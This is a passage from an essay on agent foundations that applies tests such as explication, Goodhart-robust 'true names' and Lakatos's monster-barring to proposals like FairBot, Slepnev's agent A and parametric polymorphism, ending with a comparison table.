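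FairBot has some support of this kind. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* shows that FairBot matches Grim Trigger, a familiar strategy for repeated games that cooperates until the other player defects and then never cooperates again. A logician can work out what programs like FairBot do by going through a series of imaginary rounds. In each round, "PA proves that the opponent cooperates" counts as true if the opponent has cooperated in every earlier round.

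In the first round there are no earlier rounds, so the condition holds automatically and FairBot cooperates. If the opponent is another FairBot, both cooperate in every round. If the opponent always defects, FairBot defects from the second round onwards. The real game is played only once, and each program makes the move it settled on in these rounds. The results agree with those from Löb's theorem.

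However, repeated games have many possible equilibria, some of them very bad for everyone, so according to the post, the comparison is also a reason to doubt that reasoners will always find the cooperative one. The post adds that models of how agents might reach such agreements have so far covered only special cases or relied on unrealistic assumptions.

The resemblance between A and updateless decision theory is weaker evidence, because Slepnev's post came out of a conversation with that theory's originator. Weaver's use of unspecified numbers also doesn't independently support parametric polymorphism, because he was responding to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper.

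### Whether the concept leads anywhere

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word "explication" for replacing a vague concept with a precise one. He thought the new concept should be similar to the old one but need not match it perfectly. It should also be exact, fruitful and, so far as the other aims allow, simple. By "fruitful" he meant that it should help people state many general laws or, in mathematics, prove many theorems.

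One of his examples is the word "fish", which once meant more or less any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales. It fits the older usage less well, but they can say much more about the animals it covers. It would have made no sense to object that the zoologists had changed the subject.

Someone could similarly defend A by arguing that perhaps researchers had the wrong picture of trust between generations, and the right concept is an agent that settles its policy once and keeps it. The test would be whether that idea helps solve other problems. It has helped a little, since a commenter used it to explain how an agent could rely on theorems whose proofs it has forgotten. FairBot has led to much more, including PrudentBot and general results about programs that reason about each other's proofs.

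A fruitful concept can still miss part of the informal problem. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work on an ideal predictor, which considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. That work led to a theory of complexity that people use in many other fields. But the predictor is separate from the environment it predicts, so the work does not explain how an agent should learn about a world it is part of.

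The test is also slow. Nobody could have applied it to A in 2017. The result also depends on how many people work on a subject. In a field with a few dozen researchers, a good idea may lead to no further results because none of them had time to pursue it.

### Whether the definition survives a determined search

John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* is the main source for a test based on what he calls "true names". A true name is a mathematical formulation of an idea that still works when someone optimises hard for it. Many formulations work in ordinary cases but fail under a powerful search for cases where they are wrong. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being good when people make it a target.

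Suppose a designer wants one variable to reveal nothing about another, and requires their correlation to be zero. Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y be X². Their correlation is zero, yet anyone who knows X also knows Y. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, and here it is about 0.92 bits. It is zero only when neither variable carries any information about the other, so if the designer requires zero mutual information instead, no hidden connection can meet the requirement.

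Readers objected that nobody can confirm that the mutual information between two real things is exactly zero, and that it almost certainly never is. Wentworth's reply was that Goodhart problems "are about generalization, not approximation". His argument is simple to state with numbers. Suppose a measure is never more than 1 point away from the true value of any option. Choose the option that the measure rates highest:

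1. Its true value is at most 1 point below its measured value.
2. Its measured value is at least as high as that of the truly best option.
3. The measured value of the truly best option is at most 1 point below its true value.

The chosen option is therefore at most 2 points worse than the best one, however many options there are. A measure that is perfect for all but one option in a million gives no such guarantee, because a thorough search will find that option if the measure greatly overrates it.

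A researcher can test a list of requirements the same way, by looking for the easiest proposal that meets them all and checking whether it solves the informal problem. Slepnev's agent does such a search in his game and chooses a program that judges no successors, so the game's score is not a reliable measure of whether an agent can judge them.

This test is hard to pass conclusively. Surviving many searches suggests that a definition is right, but a more determined search might still succeed. The test also doesn't explain what makes a definition good. Robustness seems to follow from having the right concept, which people usually have to find in some other way.

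### Exclusions and repairs

After finding a counterexample, researchers have to decide how to change the requirements. The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied this in *Proofs and Refutations*, an imaginary classroom discussion of Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces. In such a solid, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces should equal 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

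One student suggests a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hole hidden inside it. This solid has twice as many vertices, edges and faces as an ordinary cube, so V − E + F is 4 instead of the 2 that Euler's formula predicts. Another student wants to save the formula by redefining "polyhedron" to exclude the hollow cube, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. The new definition removes this counterexample but gives no reason to think there won't be others.

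Lakatos preferred to look for the step in the proof that fails for the counterexample. The proof in the book begins by removing one face from the solid and stretching the rest flat, as if it were made of rubber. That can't be done with the hollow cube, because its inner surface is separate from its outer one. So the formula should apply to solids that can be flattened in this way. This condition came from examining the hollow cube, but it also excludes a square picture frame with mitred corners, for which the result is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

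Slepnev's suggestion of a "no meta-quining principle" is close to monster-barring, since it describes what A does and forbids it. A repair in Lakatos's sense would start from the loophole in the Vingean condition, which covers the answers but not the choice of successor. It would make a good choice of successor depend on something the parent could not have worked out beforehand. This would also exclude other fixed choices of successor, such as a program that always names itself.

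Some of the successful changes to other problems are justified by more than the case that prompted them. Examples are Jackson's restriction to bounded mechanisms and the requirement that a program respond to its opponent's behaviour.

In the comments on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, one commenter defined a version of updateless decision theory (UDT) in which an agent takes the action for which it can prove the highest utility. In the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, this agent swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will. Another commenter said that a person with much less computing power could beat the agent by refusing to swerve, because the agent would foresee this and swerve.

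The first commenter conceded that the person would win by assuming that the agent's proof system is consistent. The commenter then asked for an opponent that wins without that assumption, swerves against a copy of itself, and doesn't separate the agent from its environment. Each condition excludes an opponent already known to beat the agent. The commenter gave no reasons for the conditions, though there may be good ones.

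Sometimes it becomes clear only later whether a formal solution addresses the informal problem. A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asked whether someone could alter a utility function in situations far from an agent's best policy without changing which policy is best. The reply agreed that this was possible, for example by making the function zero after some action that the policy never takes. It admitted that a conjecture in the agenda was "obviously false" as stated and suggested fixes. A fix that only excluded this one alteration would be monster-barring. A better fix would explain what an agent's behaviour can reveal about its values in situations it never enters.

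If a story about failure seems to show that every algorithm must fail, Christiano may also add an assumption about the world and discard the stories that violate it. One such assumption is, roughly, that any strategy an AI system with bad aims could use to gain influence is also available to systems with good aims. He recommends stating these assumptions explicitly and explaining why an unrealistic story should be discarded. Others can then check whether an assumption has any justification beyond removing a counterexample.

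### Three proposals compared

The table shows the results of applying the tests to A, parametric polymorphism and FairBot. FairBot is a control, because its proof looks like a trick but researchers widely accept FairBot, at least as a toy model of cooperation. If FairBot failed a test outright, that test would be too strict.

| Test | Agent A | Parametric polymorphism | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
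| Change a feature that should not matter | Copes with harder questions, but not with having to learn during play which policy it needs | Fails if the agents know κ | Copes with rewritten code, but not with hidden code |
| Find where the difficulty went | Later agents no longer make a real choice of successor | Into the unknown number κ | Löb's theorem supplies the proof that each program needs |
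| Look for a counterexample | None in the game, some in variants of it | A successor that keeps the goal but adds harmful ones | CooperateBot, against which it could safely defect for an extra point |
| Compare independent definitions | Resembles updateless decision theory, but not independently | Resembles Weaver's constants, but not independently | Matches Grim Trigger |
| See whether the concept leads anywhere | One suggested use, for memory | Showed that one theory can serve every generation | PrudentBot and a theory of similar programs |
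| Search hard for loopholes | The highest score goes to a policy that judges no successors | The agent may approve any extra goals that leave the original one intact | No opponent can exploit it if PA is sound |

FairBot does best on these tests but does not pass them all. It cooperates with CooperateBot even though it could safely exploit it. This led Barasz and colleagues to design PrudentBot, but nobody took it as a sign that FairBot cheats. A counterexample shows that a proposal is degenerate, rather than just imperfect, only if the failure involves what made the informal problem worth solving.

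The tests give the most conflicting results for parametric polymorphism. It does fairly well by Carnap's standard because researchers learned something important from it, but it does badly when a designer changes what the agents know about κ. Both results seem right. The first will matter more to people who want formal work to reduce confusion, and the second to people who want a design for an agent.

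Fruitfulness and independent agreement help little in judging A, because few people have worked on it. The case against A rests mainly on tracing the difficulty and on what a search for the highest score produces. The tests also clarify the defence of A. If the informal problem were only to keep a line of agents answering questions correctly, judging successors would be a means to that end, like simulation in the case of FairBot, and A could legitimately omit it.

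Some of these questions have mathematical answers. Anyone can check that adding κ = 5 leads to a contradiction, that a measure accurate to within 1 point loses at most 2, or that the hollow cube gives 4. Others depend on judgement alone: which features of a problem are incidental, which part of the difficulty mattered, and whether a story about failure is plausible. ARC's researchers have a useful way to limit such judgements. They leave most of their strategies and counterexamples vague but expect to be able to make any of them more precise on request. If they can't, they take it as a sign that their intuitions have gone too far.
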